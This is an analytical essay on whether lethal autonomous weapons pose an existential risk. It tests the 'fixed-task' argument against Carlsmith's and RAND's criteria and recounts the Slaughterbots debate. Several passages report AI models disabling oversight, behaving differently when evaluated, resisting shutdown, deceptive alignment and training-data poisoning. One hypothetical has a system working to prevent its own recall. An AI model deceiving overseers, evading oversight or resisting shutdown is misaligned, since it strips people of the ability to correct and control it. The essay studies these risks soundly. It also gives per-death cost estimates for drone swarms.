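# Do lethal autonomous weapons pose an existential risk? The fixed-task argument and its limits

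## What lethal autonomous weapons are, and what counts as an existential risk

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades, in the form of guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Most of the public debate about them concerns law and ethics, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible when it can't. Some people also fear that these weapons could help to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Others make the fixed-task argument, which is that this fear confuses two technologies. A drone that hunts radars does one job, which people gave it, whereas the danger that worries many AI researchers comes from systems that plan broadly and pursue their own goals. Whether this argument succeeds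 depends a good deal on what "autonomous" and "existential" mean.

The most influential definition of the weapons is American. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the term to any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The 2012 edition had "human operator"; Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted that the word "human" had gone, but an operator is by definition a person, so the meaning is the same. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, this is the predominant view, and the Red Cross and critics of the weapons use variations of it. The American wording may not last. As CSIS's *Defining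 Autonomy* recounts, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

There is no agreed international definition, though states are closer to one than before. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a report that describes the weapons in similar terms. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP wire story, described the text as "defining" them. But in the UN transcript of a session held hours before the adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, calls the paragraph a "working characterization", and Turkey's delegate states for the record that it is merely descriptive. In November the treaty's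 members gave the experts two more years of drafting and, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, put off deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a hypothetical armed drone has the task of destroying air-defence radars in a certain valley. Before the flight, people set the boundaries of the search area and a time limit, and load a target profile, which is the description that the weapon will match against its sensor data. The profile might consist of the frequencies and pulse patterns of a few types of radar.

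Someone then launches the drone. This step, activation, is the last that requires a person in a fully autonomous engagement. The drone searches by circling over the valley while its receiver picks up transmissions, which may come from a weather radar as well as the enemy's. Software compares each signal with the profile and, when one fits closely enough, marks its source as the target. The drone then dives on the target and explodes.

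The matching step is the "select" in "select and engage". Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a legal analysis from West Point, treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the core of what makes a weapon autonomous. In the example, the people using the drone chose a kind of object, a place and a period of time, but not this particular radar, which they may not have known was there.

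Under the US Department of Defense's definitions, the same munition can be semi-autonomous in one use and autonomous in another. If an operator spots a formation of tanks and fires a homing munition at it, the munition is only semi-autonomous, even though its seeker may determine which tank it hits, because a person selected that specific group. If the operator sends the same munition to look for any tank of a given model, it counts as autonomous, because a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch drew the same line for the UN text, between a formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of objects from which the system selects.

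A weapon is still autonomous no matter how much detail people write into its target profile. The profile fixes what kind of object the weapon can attack, and the weapon selects the particular object. The fixed-task argument starts from this division.

Discussions of human control usually describe the person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms apply to the radar-hunting drone as follows.

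| Stage | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | A person launches the drone | A person launches the drone | A person launches the drone |
| Search | The drone scans the area | The drone scans the area | The drone scans the area |
| Match | The software proposes a target and a person decides | The software selects while a person watches | The software selects and nobody need be watching |
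| Attack | The drone strikes only what the person chose | The drone strikes unless the person stops it | The drone strikes |
| American category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |

The categories in the table are not always distinct. A person in the loop may make the decision before launch, as with "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target the operator has already picked. The safeguard is then partly tactical, in that the crew tries to ensure that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it switches on. A person on the loop needs a working link and enough time to intervene. If the enemy jams the link, or the whole engagement lasts two seconds, that person is in practice out of the loop.

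American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), who was earlier the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, explains this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The US Department of Defense asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and commanders can exercise that judgment before launch, when they decide where and against what to send the weapon. The department also wants each system to finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and a system that cannot do so must break off or get further input from its operator. These limits, together with the target profile, are a large part of what people mean when they call a weapon's task fixed.

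### Narrow and general AI

The American definition does not require the weapon to be intelligent. It depends on who or what selects the target, and quite simple machinery can do that. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the definition covers mundane platforms as well as futuristic ones. The shipboard guns mentioned above are an example. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe them as fully autonomous and say that dozens of countries have used them for years.

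Some governments have used a far stricter definition. In 2011, a British definition reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* observes that this seems to require something close to general AI. Anyone using that definition will conclude that autonomous weapons do not exist yet. People who argue about whether autonomous weapons are dangerous are therefore sometimes talking about different machines.

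Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small set of related tasks. Software that recognises radar signals is narrow, however accurate it is, because it cannot plan a route or write an email. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is at the opposite end of the scale. Maas and colleagues describe it as the ability to achieve many different goals and carry out many tasks in many settings, at least as well as a human in many or all domains. Large language models have made the contrast less sharp, because they are competent across a wide range of tasks and users can direct them to a new one by giving an instruction.

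Having many skills is different from being able to choose goals, since a general-purpose model can have thousands of skills and still use them only on the job in its instructions. According to the fixed-task argument, weapons lack goal-setting autonomy, the capacity to choose or revise the goals they act on. Today's simplest weapons lack it because a system that can only match radar signals cannot represent any other goal, let alone adopt one. A more general system may not have that limitation, so we have to look at its behavior to tell whether it sets its own goals.

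### Existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second category includes a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, and a worldwide tyranny that is never overthrown. In both cases people are still alive, perhaps billions of them, but most of what humanity could have become is lost. The loss must be permanent, so a dictatorship that falls after eighty years is not an existential catastrophe, however horrific it is.

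A global catastrophe is much less severe than an existential one. It kills on a vast scale across several regions, but humanity may survive and recover. Maas and colleagues cite an early and influential proposal by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which 10,000 deaths might not be enough but 10 million would be, as would 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, even if some part of the world escaped unharmed. The wide range between those death tolls makes little difference for most subjects in this field, because their scenarios involve hundreds of millions of deaths or more. But a plausible weapons disaster might kill several hundred thousand people, or a few million. Maas and colleagues therefore set their threshold within that range, at one million or more deaths across at least several regions, over a period of anywhere from minutes to several years. They admit that any threshold is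 contestable, and add that researchers disagree on where global catastrophe ends and existential risk begins.

Both numbers are far below extinction. With a little over 8 billion people alive, 10 million deaths is about one person in 800, and one million is about one in 8,000. The Second World War killed about 70 million people, seven times the higher threshold and around 3% of everyone then living, yet the world's population was growing again within a few years. Even a completely convincing argument that autonomous weapons could kill a million people would fall far short of showing that they pose an existential risk.

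A low death toll can also mislead. A regime that used weapons to make its rule permanent and worldwide would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed fewer than a million people, which is below Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe.

A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely but cannot cause one alone. For example, drought makes it more likely that a dropped match will burn down a forest, but it does not start the fire.

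### Three questions in one

"Do autonomous weapons pose an existential risk?" can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides slide between them.

The question can mean whether the weapon itself could turn on humanity. For that to happen, a system would have to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and do so capably enough that people could not stop it. An ordinary malfunction is different. If the drone in the valley mistakes the weather radar for a military one and destroys it, the US Department of Defense would call that an unintended engagement. The causes it lists for such failures include coding errors, jamming, decoys and human mistakes. People may die as a result, but the drone is still carrying out its assigned task, though badly, and it can continue only until it runs out of fuel or ammunition.

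The question can also be whether people could use the weapons to cause an existential catastrophe. In that case, the weapons may work perfectly and carry out every order as intended. The risk depends on who gives the orders, how many weapons they have, and whether anyone can refuse or resist.

The question can also mean whether the weapons make some other catastrophe more likely. In that case they are a risk factor, and may kill very few people directly. The usual worry is that a clash grows into a war between nuclear powers. Maas and colleagues build their chapter around this distinction, asking whether military AI could be a global catastrophic risk in its own right or contribute to one. They did not think autonomous weapons alone were likely to reach even the million-death threshold in the near term, given what such weapons cost and how many anyone could build. They thought the potential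 for catastrophe was significantly higher where AI and nuclear weapons interact.

The fixed-task argument directly addresses only the question of whether the weapon could turn on humanity. Its premise is that the weapon acts on a task, and within limits, that people have set and it cannot change. If this is true, it is a good reason to think that the weapon will not develop goals of its own, but not a reason to trust the people who set the task. People who fear a dictator with a million drones are already worried that the drones will do what the dictator orders. The premise also does not rule out an accidental war. Two patrols of armed drones from rival states could fire on each other without breaking their instructions, starting a battle that neither government had ordered.

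## The case that weapons with fixed tasks do not threaten humanity

Written out in full, the fixed-task argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Present autonomous weapons act only within a target profile, an area and a period of time that people choose.
2. An AI that endangered humanity by its own action would need broad competence, the ability to plan, and an understanding of its own situation.
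3. Present autonomous weapons lack these.
4. Therefore, present autonomous weapons do not endanger humanity by their own action.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, so the argument depends less on the fixed task than its name suggests. If a dangerous AI must have certain abilities and the weapons lack them, then the weapons are not that kind of AI, whatever tasks people have given them. The limits on target, area and time are evidence that the weapons lack those abilities, because a machine that matches radar signals for two hours doesn't need to understand politics. These limits also cap the damage when the machine goes wrong.

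### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Much of the fear comes from the word "autonomous". In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) distinguishes two meanings of the word. Engineers use it for a machine that can operate without human guidance, while philosophers use it for an agent that decides its own goal. Totschnig gives autonomous weapons as an example of the engineers' meaning. People have already set such a weapon's purpose, which is to neutralise "all and only enemy combatants in the chosen area of operation". The only open question is whether it can do this in the messy conditions of a real battlefield.

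This is the difference between fixed-task and goal-setting autonomy, and it supports the first premise well. Even a weapon that works perfectly without supervision is autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

Most writers on the long-term risks of AI think that a rational machine would never change its final goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve that goal. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed. Totschnig thinks this view relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that a general AI might well revise its final goal as it came to understand the world and itself. His claim is about what is possible in principle, and it applies to machines with a general understanding of the world, not to a drone that compares radar pulses with a list.

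The line between the two kinds of autonomy is harder to draw in software than in philosophy, however. The view that Totschnig attacks assumes that the machine predicts the effects of its actions perfectly. No real system does, so a machine could take an action without foreseeing that it would change its goal. A machine can also keep one final goal for ever and still have enormous freedom. A system whose goal is to serve humanity might make paper clips until it judged that there were enough, then switch to vaccines, then to flood defences. Most people would call it fully autonomous, even though its final goal never changed.

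The same thing could happen with a weapon. Suppose a commander gives a drone the task of keeping the air defences in a valley out of action, without a list of radar pulses to look for. The task is fixed, but a capable enough system could pursue it by attacking the radar, then the generator that powers the radar, then the lorries that bring diesel for the generator, and then the garage that repairs the lorries. The machine would have chosen nearly everything except the purpose. The first premise is therefore reassuring only if people fix the task at the level of the target profile, because a task as broad as "win" rules out very little.

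*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale that Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves the objectives that people set for it. At level 2 it can also adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it can develop its own objectives. The radar-hunting drone is at level 1 if it flies a preset pattern and at level 2 if it can change its route to avoid a storm. The scale is useful, but attacking the diesel lorry could count as an adaptation (level 2) or a new objective (level 3), depending on how one describes it.

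People easily mistake complicated behaviour for a will of one's own. Wheeler's *Autonomy* discusses an account by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how far an agent's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far the behaviour emerges from within the system instead of from an outside design, and how far the agent can inspect and modify its own mechanisms. One of Wheeler's examples of emergence is a computer simulation in which each virtual bird follows three rules, roughly "don't get too close to your neighbours", "don't get too far from them" and "match their speed". The birds form a flock that stays together and flows around obstacles without a leader.

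A drone swarm, in which many drones coordinate with one another with little or no individual control, can work in much the same way. It would score high on Boden's emergence dimension even though it could not choose its own purpose. Wheeler thinks the extinction scenario requires an agent that can form its own plan for its life and revise it in light of experience, and that even a system scoring high on all three dimensions would fall short of this.

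### What a dangerous AI would need

The second premise, that an AI must be broadly competent to endanger humanity, needs a defence because many machines without goals of their own have killed people.

The best argument that weapons with fixed tasks do not threaten humanity comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith raised this to more than 10% a year later. The paper contrasts such an AI with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. A machine that doesn't seek power may also do a great deal of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people switch it off. It is therefore hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before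 it reached an existential scale. The same limit does not apply to a system that can outwit the people trying to stop it.

Carlsmith gives such a system three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
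- **Strategic awareness.** The model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Other writers on existential risk make a similar distinction. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, replying to a sceptic, lists wars with autonomous weapons among the possible consequences of AI, but calls a machine more intelligent than humans the most significant worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) finds that the scenario in which AI "goes rogue" typically assumes AGI or something beyond it.

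RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. It published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

A RAND team that wargamed whether an AI could wipe out humanity found that this would be hard. If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated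 themselves. The other method that might work was to release a few hundred megatons of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which would make the planet too hot to live on. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

Vermeer's team concluded that in every case the AI would need four things to succeed: an objective to cause extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that nobody stopped it, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The team also thought it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. Drones appear in RAND's scenarios as equipment an AI might use to spray a virus over a population, and the danger there comes from the AI directing them.

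RAND probably set its bar too high for this question. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country then surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could do as it liked with everyone else, without needing to act quickly.

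The Dutch case is an imperfect precedent, since a human army was already in the country and the occupation ended after five years. But the objection is right that a permanent takeover, which would also be an existential catastrophe, would require less than extinction. The AI would not need a goal of killing people, and it could make them do its maintenance. It would still need control over important systems and the ability to outwit or coerce the people who run them, so the second premise holds in a weaker form.

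### What the Pentagon's scientists concluded in 2017

The claim that weapons lack these abilities has support from scientists who advise the US government. In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of these scientists, published a study of AI that the Defense Department had requested. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON called the fear that AI poses an existential threat at best "uninformed". The group traced this fear to dire predictions about AGI, which it considered a small area of research that received more attention than its success warranted.

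The JASON scientists accepted that many American weapons already had some autonomy. But they wrote, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, that these weapons were "in no sense a step–not even a small step" towards the ability to set independent goals. Like Totschnig, they objected that "autonomy" can mean either freedom of will or following a complicated set of rules in response to complicated sensor data. The word "automatic" would be enough for the second meaning. They thought the Pentagon might be adding to the public's confusion by talking about "autonomous weapons".

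The study has limits that the headlines about it left out. JASON received only unclassified briefings, largely from academics, and heard nothing about the Pentagon's own development programmes. More importantly, its assessment of general AI is now out of date. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes the finding that there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". One expert whom Motherboard consulted went further, comparing the pursuit of AGI to digging a tunnel to the moon.

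That first sentence is now out of date. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests for dangerous AI behaviour, describes a shift from AI as a "passive task tool" to general-purpose agents that pursue long-term goals, use external tools and connect to real-world systems. Large language models now match or beat people on many tests of reasoning and planning. Anyone who was unworried in 2017 because general AI was a neglected field now needs a different reason.

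The distinction between following rules and setting goals still holds, and the weapons of 2017 could only follow rules. The claim that they were "not even a small step" towards general AI holds up less well. JASON credited the sudden progress in AI at the time to multi-layer neural networks, which are also the basis of the general-purpose models that followed. Some of the technology that was about to go into the weapons was therefore a step towards general AI, even if the weapons themselves were not.

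JASON also had a worry that is hard to reconcile with the first premise. The scientists found neural networks "almost unknowably intricate", with failure modes that people had little intuition for, and they were not sure that the usual methods of checking software would work on them at all. People who load a written list of frequencies as a target profile know what they have chosen, but if the profile is a network trained on photographs of radar vehicles, they have chosen only the photographs and hope that the network has learned what they meant.

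*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) goes much further and challenges the third premise directly. The risks it lists for these weapons include goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions; resistance to shutdown; and "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well under supervision but differently once in use.

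Of these risks, goal misgeneralisation is quite possible in a narrow weapon, but deliberate resistance to shutdown is less plausible. A drone trained only on radars mounted on lorries might learn to look for a lorry with a raised mast, and then dive accurately on a television crew's broadcasting van. That would be a horrible mistake, but the drone would still be confined to the same valley and carry only one warhead. To resist shutdown, a system has to represent the fact that someone could switch it off and work out what would follow. Researchers have reason to look for that ability in a general-purpose model, but a pulse-matching program has no means of doing either.

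### Testing a radar-hunting munition

The drone in the valley is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and dives on a target that it or its operator has found. Two hypothetical versions of it are useful test cases. The basic one flies a preset pattern, compares each signal with its list and dives on a match. The improved one has a map, plans its own route around hills and guns, and predicts where a mobile radar that has stopped transmitting will turn up next.

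| Requirement | Basic munition | Improved munition |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability (Carlsmith) | No: it only sorts radar pulses | No: it sorts pulses and finds routes |
| Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | No: it follows "if match, then dive" | Yes, within the valley |
| Strategic awareness (Carlsmith) | No | No: its model holds terrain, guns and radars |
| Objective to cause extinction (RAND) | No | No |
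| Control of key physical systems (RAND) | No: it controls only its own flight and warhead | No: the same |
| Ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection (RAND) | No | No: it may fly low to hide, but it cannot mislead its crew |
| Survival without human maintainers (RAND) | No: it has a few hours of fuel | No: the same |

The one "yes" is for planning, and it matters because people who make the fixed-task argument often rely on the claim that weapons don't plan. Carlsmith's standard for planning is low. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets it, and so, as far as Carlsmith can tell, do various self-driving cars. A system can also qualify if it plans only when given a task and has no objectives the rest of the time. Its parts need not plan individually, so a swarm could qualify. Some weapons will therefore meet this standard well before they threaten humanity,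 and the fixed-task argument is stronger without the claim that weapons don't plan.

A weapon can also outperform people at a task without meeting Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability, which concerns tasks that bring power when done extremely well. JASON noted that many existing AI applications already performed better than people typically do, and the munition may well sort radar pulses faster than any human could. But the decisions that matter for power in an air campaign are which radars to destroy, when, and for what purpose, and the munition has no part in them.

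Both versions fail most clearly on strategic awareness. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system's model of the world would let it answer certain questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use that model to plan. Like AlphaGo, which models only the Go board, the improved munition fails because it models only the valley.

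A weapon can appear to defy its crew without any of this. Designers might have the munition ignore radio commands during its final dive so that the enemy can't fake an order to abort. If the crew then noticed a school bus next to the radar, they would be unable to stop the munition for the dive's last twenty seconds or so, because of a design decision a person made months earlier.

RAND's test requires a system to meet all four requirements, and the munition meets none. Carlsmith's conditions are looser because they describe only one worry, about systems that seek power, and Carlsmith says there are many other ways to worry about AI. Even so, the munition falls well short of both sets of criteria, so the third premise looks secure for a present weapon of this type.

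### A fixed goal can still be dangerous

None of Carlsmith's three conditions depends on who chose the machine's goal. RAND's conditions include an objective to cause extinction, but a person could have programmed that objective. A machine might therefore meet either set of conditions while pursuing exactly the goal someone gave it.

The classic worry about AI concerns a system whose goal stays fixed. In the scenario that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, the danger comes from the difficulty of specifying what people really want. They compare it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. The AI keeps the goal it was given, pursues it too well, and resists correction because correction would get in the way. Totschnig points out that the predominant view in this literature is that the AI's final goal never changes.

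The same fixed task could become dangerous if it were given to a more competent system. JASON's scientists overlooked this because they defined the dangerous kind of autonomy as the ability to set independent goals, which weapons don't have. If someone gave the munition's task, phrased as "no enemy radar is to transmit from this valley", to a system with all three of Carlsmith's properties, the system could work out that new radars come from factories and that its own commanders might call it off before it finished. Preventing new radars and a recall would then become instrumental goals, which the system pursued only because they helped it complete the assigned task.

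RAND concluded that extinction would not be a plausible outcome of its scenarios unless some actor was deliberately seeking it. This conflicts with the classic worry, illustrated by the Midas story, in which nobody seeks extinction and people lose out as a side effect of some other project. If RAND is right, a fixed goal does not risk extinction unless extinction is the goal. But it would be rash to rely on this conclusion, because RAND studied three methods of killing everyone, and a very capable system could use others, or take permanent control without killing everyone.

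For present weapons the dispute makes no practical difference, since the munition is harmless to humanity on either view, but it does affect which reason one should give for confidence. A good reason is that the munition can only match radar pulses and has limited fuel. The fact that it only does what we told it to do is a poor reason, because the same would be true of the machine in the Midas story.

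### "Present" and "by their own action"

The conclusion contains two qualifications, and people who repeat the argument in conversation tend to drop both.

The phrase "by their own action" limits the fixed-task argument to weapons going rogue. Swoboda and colleagues describe a separate path to extinction, through accidents and misuse, which does not require AI to have goals that conflict with ours. Their main examples are biological and chemical weapons. The physicist Max Tegmark made the same distinction when Motherboard asked him about the JASON study. He agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, but still wanted an international treaty because he thought an arms race in autonomous weapons would empower terrorists. *ForesightSafety Bench* classifies autonomous weapons under catastrophic and existential risks, but the dangers it lists are unintended escalation, bias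 and the loss of human oversight over lethal force. Someone could accept every premise of the fixed-task argument and still agree with that classification.

The word "present" matters because general-purpose AI already has some of what the second premise requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently than in ordinary use. That is a modest form of understanding one's own situation, and no munition in the table has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems using limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios, and cites research on whether models resist shutdown or replicate themselves. It treats such results as evidence about the components of a loss of control, not as evidence that current systems could cause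 one.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar assessment from September. AI would have to get much better at making long-range plans, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, getting into systems that control things in the real world and stopping people from switching it off, though there have been recent cases of agents acting maliciously on their own. Developers of general-purpose systems are either deliberately improving each of these abilities or struggling to prevent it. The third premise is true of weapons as long as those systems stay out of them, but it does not establish how long that will be. People might also remove the barrier knowingly, since the Singapore document warns that a loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system.

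### A flat denial

Adewumi and colleagues reject the conclusion, writing that lethal autonomous weapons with level 2 autonomy and no responsible human oversight are "sufficient as existential threat". Level 2 on Zeigler's scale is the ability to adapt to changes in the environment, such as by finding a way around a hill. The improved munition has this ability, so their claim, read literally, implies that it threatens humanity's existence when used without responsible human oversight.

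The proposed mechanism seems to be that AI systems could modify their goals, which Adewumi and colleagues discuss just before making the claim. They cite Totschnig for the possibility and experiments on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) for recent examples, and say the idea is more disturbing because armed forces are considering AI for weapons. But by their own account, a system that replaces its assigned goal with another is at level 3, which makes it a different kind of machine from the one in the claim. The experiments also involve a different kind of machine. In one, models tried to disable oversight when researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This fits the Midas story rather well but tells us little about munitions.

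Adewumi and colleagues also offer an argument that would work at level 2. Autonomous weapons may lower the threshold for going to war, because leaders can pursue military aims without putting their own soldiers at risk. This is plausible, but it makes the weapons a risk factor, and the catastrophe would have to come from the war. They also discuss data poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored examples to a system's training data. Fewer than 50 can sometimes be enough to cause a specific misbehaviour in a system that otherwise performs normally. An enemy might well do this to a fleet of drones, but the paper doesn't connect it to extinction, and the hostile intent would be the attacker's.

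More than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers and some 27,800 other people signed an open letter calling for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. People can support a ban for many reasons, so signing the letter does not mean they believe these weapons could cause human extinction.

Anyone who argues that level 2 weapons could cause an existential catastrophe must explain how there would be enough of them and what would keep the attacks going. A munition that adapts to its surroundings still needs people to build it, fuel it, arm it and launch it again the next day, millions of times over. Adewumi and colleagues don't explain how this would happen. The obvious explanation is that a government or an army wants the killing to continue, and in that case it hardly matters whether the weapon can choose its own goals.

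## The case that obedient weapons are dangerous enough in human hands

A government that wants a massacre needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Autonomous weapons could cut that number to a handful. On this view, the weapons could be catastrophic even if the fixed-task argument is right about their limits, because the danger depends on how many of them one person can direct.

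### One person, many weapons

An army that buys twice as many rifles can't do twice as much harm unless it also recruits twice as many soldiers to fire them. Jones (2021) argues in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* that autonomous weapons remove this limit, because one person can activate a swarm of any size, so the harm depends only on the number of weapons. Jones was writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology and campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

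Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions for this reason. Software might coordinate 10,000 drones without these layers. That would make the force faster but also remove several hundred officers, any of whom might have leaked the plan or balked at it.

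The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, uses this idea to define weapons of mass destruction. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) counts something as one if a single person can use it to directly kill many people "with very little additional support structure". Guns, tanks and aircraft don't qualify because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people using them. Small drones that hunt people would qualify, but the radar-hunting munition probably wouldn't. Aguirre worries much less about weapons that attack military vehicles and installations.

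The definition of a weapon of mass destruction depends on how many people have to cooperate when the weapon is used, not on how many people build, store or transport it. A swarm needs a great deal of that support, but so does a nuclear missile, which everyone counts as a weapon of mass destruction.

The weapon doesn't need to set its own goals in this scenario. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), illustrates this with a mock computer program that has three instructions: find a human, kill the human, repeat. A weapon running this program would satisfy the first premise of the fixed-task argument if someone also gave it an area and a time limit, and it would have none of the abilities in the second.

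Aguirre also estimated what such an attack would cost. He assumed that mass production could bring the price of a small lethal drone down to $100. If half of them succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200. He then doubled the figure to allow for delivery:

($100 ÷ 0.5) × 2 = $400 per death

At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Aguirre cites an estimate of 200,000 deaths from a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco. He puts the cost of a nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions in development. Maas and colleagues cite lower figures for North Korea, at $18 million to $53 million per warhead, so the swarm would not be much cheaper for a country that already has nuclear weapons. It would appeal to a country that has none, because making drones doesn't require uranium.

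Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, puts the price of the small explosive drones that now dominate the war in Ukraine at about $500 each, and reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. With those numbers, Aguirre's formula gives $4,000 per death, ten times his figure, and 100,000 deaths would cost $400 million. Attacks on civilians might succeed more often, since most civilians don't have the jammers and guns that soldiers at the front have. But even at $400 million, dozens of governments could afford such an attack.

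### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

Most people who know this argument know it from *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional video that FLI released in November 2017 during United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. In the video, armed forces develop tiny drones that recognise a person's face, fly at the person and explode. Terrorists get hold of the drones, and in one scene a swarm attacks students at a university. The video had more than two million views within a few weeks.

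Scharre responded in December with CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the think tank where he works.) He thought the film was excellent propaganda and a poor argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed, but said that the plot also relied on four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
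- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Aguirre, Ariel Conn, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all associated with the campaign for a ban, published a point-by-point reply. As Turchin summarises it, they argued that countries may have good reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain drones in large numbers. In their conclusion, which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes, they continued "to find plausible the view" that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also thought an arms race would shift power from states, which treaties and trade partly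 restrain, towards groups with no such constraints.

The two sides ended up agreeing on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre concluded, in an extract published by CNAS (2018), that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because so much depends on politics and on how institutions react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected more attacks like the then-recent one by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria, but larger and with more autonomy. He did not expect non-state groups to reach a scale that would justify the term "mass destruction".

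That prediction has held up so far. States have launched by far the largest drone attacks since then, and no terrorist group has killed on anything like the scale shown in the film. Scharre's first assumption looks less fanciful now that governments mass-produce small lethal drones, though they make them for the battlefield. By 2020, Aguirre had moved towards Scharre's position on terrorists, writing that smaller states making or buying the weapons posed a far greater risk.

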